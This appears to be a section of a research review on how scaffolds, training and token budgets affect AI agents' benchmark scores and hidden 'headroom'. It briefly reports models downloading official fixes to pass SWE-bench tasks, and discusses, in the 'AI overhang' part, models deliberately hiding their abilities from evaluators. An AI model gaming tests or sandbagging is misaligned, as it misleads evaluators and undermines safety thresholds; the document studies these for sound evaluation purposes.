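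The most recent results showed signs of convergence, but AISI couldn't attribute them to a cause. Scaffolds may be losing their effect, as the headroom hypothesis predicts. Scores may also be nearing the benchmark's maximum. Or scaffold builders may need time to adapt to each new model, in which case the gap could open again. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need tasks that models still often fail and scaffolds that developers keep up to date.

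### Claude Code and Codex against simpler scaffolds

A METR test from February 2026 used up-to-date scaffolds. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. It normally uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions and others rate them. Some readers had doubted METR's results because Anthropic and OpenAI put a lot of work into their own products, Claude Code and Codex, and optimise them for their own models.

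METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop, on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. It then recalculated the results on many bootstrap samples, which are random sets of tasks drawn from the original ones with repeats allowed. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what two equally good scaffolds would give, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

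A figure near 50% doesn't limit how large the true difference could be, and METR concluded only that the products don't make a huge difference. It listed several reasons for caution:

- Its versions of the two products were still rough. They had some trouble with timeouts, and the scoring code rejected some correct answers over stray spaces or line breaks until METR rescored them.
- GPT-5-Codex, the version of GPT-5 made for coding, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did. METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a big effect.
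- Claude Code might have needed more tokens, although quadrupling its budget barely changed a preliminary result.

People mostly use both products interactively, and this showed in the runs. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a short report addressed to a user who wasn't there, for instance offering to commit its changes to git. METR suggests that the lack of dialogue may have put the model in unfamiliar conditions. If so, the model had a format mismatch despite plenty of agent training, and the specialised scaffold may have made it worse.

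Opus 4.5 had different problems in Claude Code. In one run, it found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it instead of going back. On a task that limited the number of queries, it several times used up most of them running a script that didn't print the results.

METR also found preliminary evidence that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. So each model's baseline was probably the better of METR's two scaffolds for that model, which left less room for a product's scaffold to raise the score.

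### Changing the scaffold or just running it again

An agent's score varies between runs even when its set-up stays the same. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a study in which ten runs of one set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. They therefore compared each scaffold change with a rerun.

The researchers ran seven recent models in three scaffolds. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and no help managing its context. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, long instructions, and automatic summaries when the context fills up. The researchers cut off internet access after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix in 71% of early attempts.

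On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold turned a pass into a fail, or the reverse, on 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the same scaffold also did so on 13%, while changing the model did so on 26%. Four of the models also ran on most of the easier tasks, with these pass rates (two figures mean two runs):

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 | 66.6 |
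| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 | 82.9, 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2). This closely resembles AISI's comparison of a simple loop with an elaborate scaffold. However, AISI used the best scaffold then available for the benchmark, while Claude Code is a general product, so a scaffold designed for SWE-bench might still add more.

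Opus 5.5 has almost no room to improve on these tasks, but that can't explain the weaker models' results. Qwen3.6-35B solved only 13 to 15 of the 45 hardest tasks in the simple scaffold, and 10 or 11 in Claude Code. A single comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time. Across all seven models, though, Claude Code's average lead on the hard tasks was 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

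The exceptions involved particular pairs of model and scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode doesn't continue a reply that reaches the output limit. That ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set. An evaluator could gain several points by fixing a fault like OpenCode's handling of the output limit, but would have to look for such faults separately in each pair.

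Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code. The number of hard tasks it solved was within one of its total in the current release. They cite another study in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, all running the same model, brought no significant gain but nearly doubled token use.

These results make it more likely that the convergence AISI saw was real, at least for software repair, but they don't show that agent training caused it. Liu and Han tested no chat-era models, so the evidence that scaffolds once mattered more comes from other studies that used different scaffolds. Newer models are also more capable in general, and could perform better with a bare command line for that reason alone.

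### General assistant tasks

The strongest evidence against convergence is a 28-point gap between scaffolds on the GAIA assistant tasks, which Starace reported in June 2026. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. The second used a planner to set out the next steps, an actor to carry them out and a rater to decide whether the answer was good enough. The third had the model write a full plan, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

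Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The Claude models followed that pattern on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between scaffolds. The table gives success rates on the harder tasks, calculated from the published counts excluding attempts affected by a software fault at Anthropic. The last column compares only the second and third scaffolds.

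| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap | Gap with the same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 3.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.6 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

The ReAct loop had to operate a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effect of the tools with that of the scaffold's structure. With the same tools, Opus 4.7's gap almost disappears and Haiku's stays at 26 points. So within the Claude family, the smaller models depend more on structure, as Starace had originally predicted.

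Starace also switched off reasoning for every model. A scaffold that makes the model plan first may add less when the model already plans in its reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use. But the tools are part of the scaffold, and for an evaluator who had tried only the ReAct version, most of the 28 points would have been real headroom.

Other results suggest that scaffolds still matter for this kind of work, at least with smaller models. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on office and personal-assistant tasks. Switching the trained model to a stronger scaffold, ZeroClaw, raised its pass@3 from 59.6 to 73.9. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), one model repeatedly revises a scaffold after studying failed runs. A scaffold revised by Opus 4.6 raised Haiku 4.5's score on GAIA2, another set of assistant tasks, from 30.0 to 35.6.

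A similar approach failed on command-line work. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports that automatically revising the scaffold raised scores on the Terminal-Bench tasks used to develop it, but the average score on held-out tasks was 63.2 both before and after. The contrast with the assistant tasks fits the headroom hypothesis, because developers have done most of their agent training on software and search. However, the two studies used different methods and models, so the difference in tasks may not explain the different results.

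### Scaffolds can change the cost without changing the score

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study for a workshop at the ICML conference, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, and the 95% interval for the largest difference ran from 0 to 18. The number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times:

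| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: pass rate | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: pass rate | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's figure for Qwen works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns, which is very little for an agent that normally sends its whole history to the model at every turn. The other two scaffolds' totals include the repeated history, while Goose reports only a single total. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible reason for part of the gap.

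Liu and Han calculated costs from prices and token counts for each run, and found smaller differences. The most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, and under 10% more with Opus 5.5. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But mini-SWE-agent used more tokens overall with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps in it instead of 104.

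Cost also explains most of the apparent conflict with Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who in 2026 analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard records accuracy and cost on several agentic benchmarks, usually with one general scaffold and one made for the benchmark. The benchmark and the logarithm of the price together explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

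An invented example shows how scaffolds can matter so much in this analysis without changing accuracy. Suppose accuracy normally rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in spending, and two scaffolds both score 50% but one costs 40 times as much. Because log₁₀ 40 is about 1.6, the expensive scaffold would be expected to score about 16 points higher. The analysis therefore rates it about 16 points worse than its cost would predict, even though the two are equally accurate.

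The general scaffold is also an unusual baseline, because it makes the model write Python code for every action, including a web search. Gundlach and colleagues point out that another baseline would have given different results, and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. They also say they lack the data to tell whether scaffolds' effects have changed over time. Their analysis therefore doesn't contradict the convergence finding.

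| Study | Models | Baseline | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | The strongest up to October 2025 | Minimal loop | Accuracy in software repair | Gap of almost 40% in late 2024, then signs of convergence |
| METR | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Well-tested general scaffolds | Time horizon | No clear difference |
| Liu and Han | Seven recent models | Simple loop, and reruns | Accuracy in software repair | About the same as a rerun, with a few exceptions |
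| Vats and Golev | Two recent models | Other full scaffolds | Accuracy and tokens on command-line tasks | 0 to 8 points, up to 40 times the tokens |
| Starace | Five recent models, reasoning off | Loop with different tools | Accuracy on assistant tasks | Up to 28 points |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 models of various ages | One general scaffold | Accuracy at a given price | Scaffolds explain more than models |

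On software tasks with a sound baseline, the choice of scaffold now changes accuracy little, but cost still varies a lot. That variation is a form of headroom for anyone with a fixed budget. If one scaffold really costs a fortieth as much as another, the same money buys 40 attempts instead of one, which is valuable when a test can identify the successful attempt.

### Models that trained inside one scaffold

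A change of scaffold is a clean test only if the model is equally used to both. If a developer trained the model in one of them, a higher score there may reflect practice and not a better design. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) includes an experiment that separates the two. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on the same assistant tasks, once in ZeroClaw alone and once in three scaffolds, using SFT and RL both times:

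| Training | Score in ZeroClaw | Score in OpenClaw | Score in Codex | ZeroClaw's lead over Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 20.3 |
| In ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 29.2 |
| In all three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 | 16.0 |

Switching from Codex to ZeroClaw raised the score by 20 points before this training, 29 after training in ZeroClaw alone and 16 after training in all three scaffolds. More agent training can therefore make a scaffold's benefit look larger or smaller, depending on which scaffolds the model trained in. Training in ZeroClaw alone still helped a little in the other two scaffolds, so the model learned something besides ZeroClaw's conventions.

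*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a model trained with a single scaffold may come to rely on the order in which that scaffold presents earlier steps, or on its cues for when to check work and when to stop. The developers therefore varied the scaffolds during RL, as NVIDIA did in its midtraining.

Models that learned by imitation can depend heavily on the scaffold they were trained in. Thangarajah (2026), in *DCAS*, found that models fine-tuned on trajectories from OpenHands did well there but much worse in other scaffolds, by as much as 29 points according to Liu and Han's summary. The models hadn't shown this drop before fine-tuning. RL may cause less of this dependence. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), an imitation-trained model produced valid submissions 17.7% of the time in one unfamiliar scaffold, compared with 83.9%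 for an RL-trained version.

For closed models, the likely bias favours the developer's own product. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard. They speculate that Anthropic may train its models inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit them, though they say their data can't establish this. If so, Claude Code should have had an advantage in the other tests too. Yet Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop, and with Opus 5.5, Claude Code led by at most about 2 points in Liu and Han's tests. DeepSeek's own scaffold gave its V4-Flash model no clear advantage either.

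Some researchers now deliberately develop models and scaffolds together. *VACE* (2026) alternates between training the model and revising its scaffold, and tests each revision with the updated model before training continues, because some revisions lowered the score. If this became standard, a model's default score would already reflect a scaffold made for it, and an outside evaluator who switched to a different scaffold would often get a lower score.

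A model trained in many scaffolds may score about the same in all of them, but this shows only that it no longer struggles with their formats. A new kind of scaffold, or more fine-tuning, could still raise its scores substantially.

### The dispute over an "AI overhang"

A 2025 dispute on LessWrong centred on this possibility. Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open models at the company Conjecture, argued that AI companies are creating an overhang, a stock of abilities that existing models have but nobody has yet learned to use. When OpenAI released GPT-3, people didn't know about most of the abilities they have since found in it. Companies put far more effort into building the next model than into studying earlier ones, so Alfour expects today's models to have untapped abilities as well. A safety rule triggered when a model reaches some dangerous level of ability could then take effect too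 late, because better techniques might already take the model past that level.

One commenter thought the overhang had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because RL now brings out much of the easily reached ability, at least on the kinds of task used in training. Models' ability on messy real-world work might still be under-elicited. The commenter suggested bounding that gap by assuming that a model could do as well on messy work as on the tasks it was trained on.

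The two sides also disagreed about how much scaffolds help. One participant said that products such as Cursor and Claude Code are much better at coding mainly because of their scaffolding. Another pointed out that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line and 74% in a fuller set-up. This participant doubted that giving a model even the best scaffold from three years later would help more than switching to a model released six months later.

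Alfour replied that the overhang had grown in some ways and shrunk in others, but that people consistently underestimate it. Alfour expects that in three years users will know how to get much more out of today's models, as they have learned to do with older ones. A good example from the chat era is GPT-4, which scored much higher on SWE-bench Lite with a later scaffold.

Part of the disagreement is about how much effort to count. The commenters mostly had in mind existing methods at a reasonable cost, while Alfour included methods not yet invented. For existing scaffolds and software tasks, the 2026 results support the commenters' view, since a year of changes to Claude Code did not measurably raise Opus 5's score. The results are much weaker evidence about future methods, or about prompts and fine-tuning.

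The AI researcher David Scott Krueger tentatively gave another reason to think the overhang might be growing. He argued that current elicitation methods would probably fail on sufficiently advanced systems, and that a gradual decline seems more natural to expect than a sudden failure. Evaluators usually worry about this only if a model is deliberately hiding its abilities, but Krueger doubts that such hiding is all or nothing, or that evaluators would always notice it. He therefore considers a rough bound on the gap useful but not enough for a high-confidence safety claim. Comparing scaffolds can't settle this, because if a model withheld an ability in every scaffold, there would be no gap to measure.

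## Where does agentic headroom remain?

Even the commenters who thought the overhang had shrunk suspected that models were still under-elicited on work unlike their training tasks. The headroom hypothesis also predicts this, because developers have concentrated agent training on software and web search, and extra effort should raise scores more in formats they covered less. Headroom may also have grown in well-practised formats, because newer models can make good use of far more tokens than older ones.

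### Unfamiliar scaffolds and tools

A low score in a new format is evidence of headroom only if the model can do the same work in another format. Otherwise the model may lack the skill. Peng and colleagues, who built the Orchard models, made this comparison by testing three open software-repair models on SWE-bench Verified in different scaffolds, including Kimi-CLI, which had supplied none of the models' training data.

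| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Kimi-CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-SWE | 64.0 | No valid score | No valid score |
| OpenSWE-32B | 62.4 | 54.9 | 3.6 |
| Orchard-SWE | 62.1 | 64.3 | 45.0 |

Scale-SWE wrote malformed tool calls in every scaffold except OpenHands. OpenSWE-32B fixed most of the bugs when run in OpenHands but scored 59 points lower in Kimi-CLI, so an evaluator who tried only Kimi-CLI would have missed that headroom. Orchard-SWE was trained on trajectories from both OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, and it lost much less when the scaffold changed. It also started from a newer model than OpenSWE-32B, so training on a second scaffold may not explain the whole difference.

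*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tests agents by changing an environment's interface without making the tasks harder. Some agents that had learned by imitation kept using the old action names or format after the change.

Training on varied interfaces helps, but mostly with similar variations. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments on tool schemas, the structured descriptions of each tool's name and arguments. SFT on altered schemas raised Qwen3-4B's score by 14.6 points on the alterations used in training, by 8.8 on new combinations of them and by 11.2 on stronger versions. On a new kind of alteration, the score fell by 2.4 points. RL on a mixture of seven variants added 3.0 points on those variants and only 0.3 on others.

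Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied whole scaffolds. They divided a scaffold into five parts: the system prompt, the tools, the feedback, the handling of context and the workflow. With three versions of each part, they could build 243 scaffolds. They then trained one copy of a model with RL in a single scaffold and another copy, for the same number of steps, in 18 of them. These are average scores on three benchmarks of office and general computer work:

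| Model | Test scaffold | Before RL | RL in one scaffold | RL in 18 scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18 new combinations | 19.3 | 31.1 | 40.9 |
| | Claude Code | 24.5 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 18 new combinations | 30.8 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| | Claude Code | 32.0 | 35.4 | 41.2 |

Claude Code is a harder test than the new combinations, which reuse parts that the second copy had already practised. On Claude Code, training in one scaffold added only 3 to 4 points, while the same amount of training spread across 18 scaffolds added 9 to 13. Variety itself therefore seems to matter, which NVIDIA's midtraining results couldn't show.

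### ReTerm

Training in one scaffold transferred better in the *ReTerm* study (October 2026). Xie, Feng and colleagues taught a 9-billion-parameter model to recover from its own failures on command-line tasks. When an attempt failed, they saved the state of the computer and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continue from there. They fine-tuned the smaller model on about 6,000 successful recoveries, then trained it with RL on new tasks and on recovering from its own recent failures.

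All the training took place in a simple ReAct loop with a command line. The researchers then tested the model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in that scaffold and three others:

| Scaffold | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop used in training | 20.2 | 34.8 | 14.6 |
| Terminus-2 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 10.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 19.1 | 25.8 | 6.7 |
| OpenHands | 15.7 | 28.1 | 12.4 |

The average gain in the three other scaffolds was 9.7 points, about two thirds of the gain in the training scaffold. The differences between the scaffolds could be noise, since there were only 89 tasks and 6.7 points is six of them. But all four scores rose, so the model learned more than the conventions of one scaffold. This agrees with *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, in which RL-trained models beat their starting models in every scaffold tested.

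Scores also rose in other domains, from 76.7 to 86.7 on the AIME 2024 maths contest, from 73.3 to 93.3 on AIME 2025, from 17.3 to 20.4 on the code-editing exercises in Aider Polyglot, and from 37.8 to 48.8 on a test of spreadsheet work. The two maths gains amount to nine problems out of 60. If they aren't due to chance, practice with the command-line format can't explain them, because the contests don't require long interaction with a computer. The model may have picked up better reasoning from its teacher.

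ReTerm's training probably started from Qwen's post-trained release of Qwen3.5-9B. The starting checkpoint already scored 73.3 on AIME 2025 and 45.2 on SWE-bench Verified, while the Qwen3.5-9B base model that Qin and colleagues tested reached at most 33.0 on SWE-bench Verified, even in a format designed for base models. Xie and colleagues name the checkpoint only as "Qwen3.5-9B". They call it the base model and describe it as "without post-training", but that could mean only that it hadn't yet had ReTerm's training. If it was the post-trained release, ReTerm's gains came on top of whatever agent training Qwen had already done.

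### Unfamiliar tasks

Transfer is weaker when the task changes as well as the scaffold. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models in one of five environments, then tested them in all five: a web shop, a search task, a crafting game, household chores and BabyAI's simple simulated world. Scores in the training environment rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one. In the other four environments, the average gains were only 3.3 and 3.4 points.

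Some individual effects were much larger than the averages, in both directions. Training on search raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training in BabyAI lowered the shopping score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the researchers concluded that the model had come to depend on the list, a format mismatch created by agent training.

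These results are limited evidence of headroom in unfamiliar environments. The larger model scored 24.1 on household chores after training in the web shop, and 92.0 after RL on the chores themselves. Closing that 68-point gap took a full RL run in the target environment, where the model could also learn the routines of one simulated world. The improvement is better evidence that specific practice works than that the model already had the ability. Frontier developers also train in thousands of environments, so their models probably transfer better than these.

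*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that RL transfers better from environments that give the agent a lot of information about their state and require complex planning. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained agents on generated optimisation problems and tested them on new families of problems. When a new family changed the structure of the decisions or restricted how the agent could probe the system, the gain was only about a quarter to two fifths as large as on families closer to the training problems.

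### Graphical computer use

Graphical computer use has some of the largest scaffold effects in current models. An agent that works this way looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGCUA*, a project at Alibaba, tested eight frontier models on 82 desktop tasks from the OSWorld-v2 benchmark. In the basic set-up, the model could use only the screen. In the full one, it could also write programs that mixed clicks with shell commands, and it decided for itself when to take a screenshot. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 45.3 to 64.9. For four of the models, the team also tested an intermediate set-up with both the screen and a shell:

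| Model | Screen only | Screen and shell | Full set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1 | – | 75.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 57.7 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 30 points here. In Liu and Han's larger set of software repairs, its score differed by less than 2 points between a simple scaffold and Claude Code. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the baselines aren't equivalent. The simple software scaffold is a command line, while the basic desktop set-up doesn't include one. Across the four models with all three scores, access to a command line accounts for about 70% of the gain. Measured from the intermediate set-up, the headroom is only 4 to 9 points.

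The shell let the models do desktop work in the format they had practised most. That fits the mismatch explanation, but it doesn't show that the models have a hidden ability to use a mouse. The gain might disappear in a program that can be used only through its buttons. Fewer compounding errors may also explain part of the result, because one command can replace a dozen clicks, and the full set-up cut the number of steps per task by about half. Zhou and colleagues report selected runs, so luck may have inflated some scores.

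A small training run suggests that models can get much better at using graphical interfaces. Peng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate websites, using about 400 trajectories and 2,200 practice tasks. It averaged 68.4% on three web benchmarks, substantially more than its 235-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher was probably at least as capable in general, so its lower score suggests it had considerable headroom on this kind of work.

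### Work that a program can't check

Developers have given models little agentic RL on work without automatic checks, so the hypothesis predicts a lot of headroom there. Direct evidence is scarce, partly because headroom is hard to measure without a checker, and it is also hard to use. Even in software repair, McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting added 16.0 points on SWE-bench Pro with feedback on whether each submission was correct, but 12.7 points without it. The early plateau on HealthBench doesn't settle the question, because its medical conversations aren't agentic tasks. A model writing a market report or planning an experiment might still do much better with more practice or a better scaffold.

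### Larger token budgets

Long projects need a lot of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs to complete software and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete them. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task took millions. Week-long work takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, even if the model could have finished them with more tokens.

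AISI's estimates of models' time horizons in cybersecurity depend heavily on the token budget. These horizons require an 80% success rate, compared with METR's usual 50%. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

These models also failed many long tasks for reasons besides the token budget. AISI's data fit a power law in which the tokens a task needs grow in proportion to the time it takes a human, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. If tokens had been the only constraint, a twentyfold increase in the budget would have extended the horizon by a factor of 20 to 72, but the horizon grew only about sevenfold.

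Newer models gained more from the extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, AISI's estimated rate of frontier progress was about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months, AISI's earlier estimate, it would grow about sixfold in a year. The horizon at the larger budget would grow about seventeenfold, so the ratio between the two would nearly triple.

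The benefit from larger token budgets seems to be recent. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, reports that extra budget rarely changed results until late 2025. Many models stopped improving early because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes or planned poorly. Recent models could use 10 to 50 times the usual budgets productively. Models first solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

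Evaluators can use these budgets with little work. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At roughly those prices, a run of a billion tokens would cost between $200 and $1,200. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. It made progress that earlier models couldn't on work that would take an engineer weeks.

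### Why AISI's two software figures don't conflict

AISI's figures for software look contradictory at first. Its article says that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro. The paper by McFadyen and colleagues, also from AISI, says typical published budgets leave little room for improvement on the same benchmarks:

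| Benchmark | Typical published budgets, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain beyond the top of the published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.93 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.47 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

One figure starts from a budget of 1 million tokens, near the bottom of both published ranges, while the paper's figure starts from the top. On SWE-bench Pro, the published range covers the whole increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

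Suppose, for example, that a model scores 53% on Terminal-Bench with 1 million tokens, 65% with 7.3 million and 66% with 10 million. Its score rises by about 25% in relative terms from the first budget to the last, but by only 1 point beyond 7.3 million tokens, the top of the published range. The article doesn't say whether its 25% is a relative increase or percentage points, but the explanation works for both.

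The published ranges are estimates, because public tests of these benchmarks usually limit time or the number of turns, and McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert those limits into tokens. The headroom for a published score therefore depends on the limit used in that test. An evaluator who stops Terminal-Bench runs at 1 million tokens leaves much more headroom than one who allows 7 million.

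Software repair is the most heavily practised agentic format, and the gain beyond its usual token budgets is small. This is not good evidence for the mismatch hypothesis, because those budgets are already larger than the 2.5 million tokens AISI had been using for cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were also still improving slowly at 10 million tokens.

### Training can close one kind of headroom and open another

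A model that gets stuck early has almost no budget headroom. The imitation-trained household agents in Liu and Qian's experiment usually failed by repeating useless actions, and a budget a hundred times larger would only have let them repeat those actions more often. But training may still be able to improve such a model a lot. If developers teach it to notice mistakes and keep working, extra tokens start to help, and budget headroom can grow even as the default score rises.

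ReTerm shows that training can help models recover from errors. The trained model recovered more often from all five types of error that Xie and colleagues examined, including bad plans and faulty checks. In four of those types, it still recovered from at most 32% of errors, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The study used a budget of 256,000 tokens per task and didn't test whether the training made larger budgets more useful.

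AISI's results fit this account but don't establish that agent training is the cause. Better pretraining may have helped newer models plan. Newer models can also solve harder tasks, which need more tokens however the model learned to do them. The scaffold also contributed, since AISI used a tool that summarised earlier work when the context filled up, and the March study couldn't precisely separate its effect from the model's.

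Starting over seems to help models less than it used to, even though longer runs now help more. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them worked. On Terminal-Bench, the six models averaged 65.7% with the single attempt and 72.0% with the ten. But newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. In 13 of the 15 pairs of models, the newer one gained less. A pattern at least this strong, in either direction, would appear by chance about 6% of the time. An evaluator who measured headroom only by restarting would conclude that it was shrinking, even though extending each run could show it growing in cybersecurity.

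Budget headroom therefore counts against the idea that agentic headroom always comes from lack of practice. The models that gain most from larger budgets are recent ones, which have probably had the most agent training. Lack of practice may still explain why chat-era models couldn't keep working productively. But the second half of the hypothesis, that modest effort can raise agentic scores a lot, can remain true even after models have had that practice. The March study gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a safety threshold without any further training.
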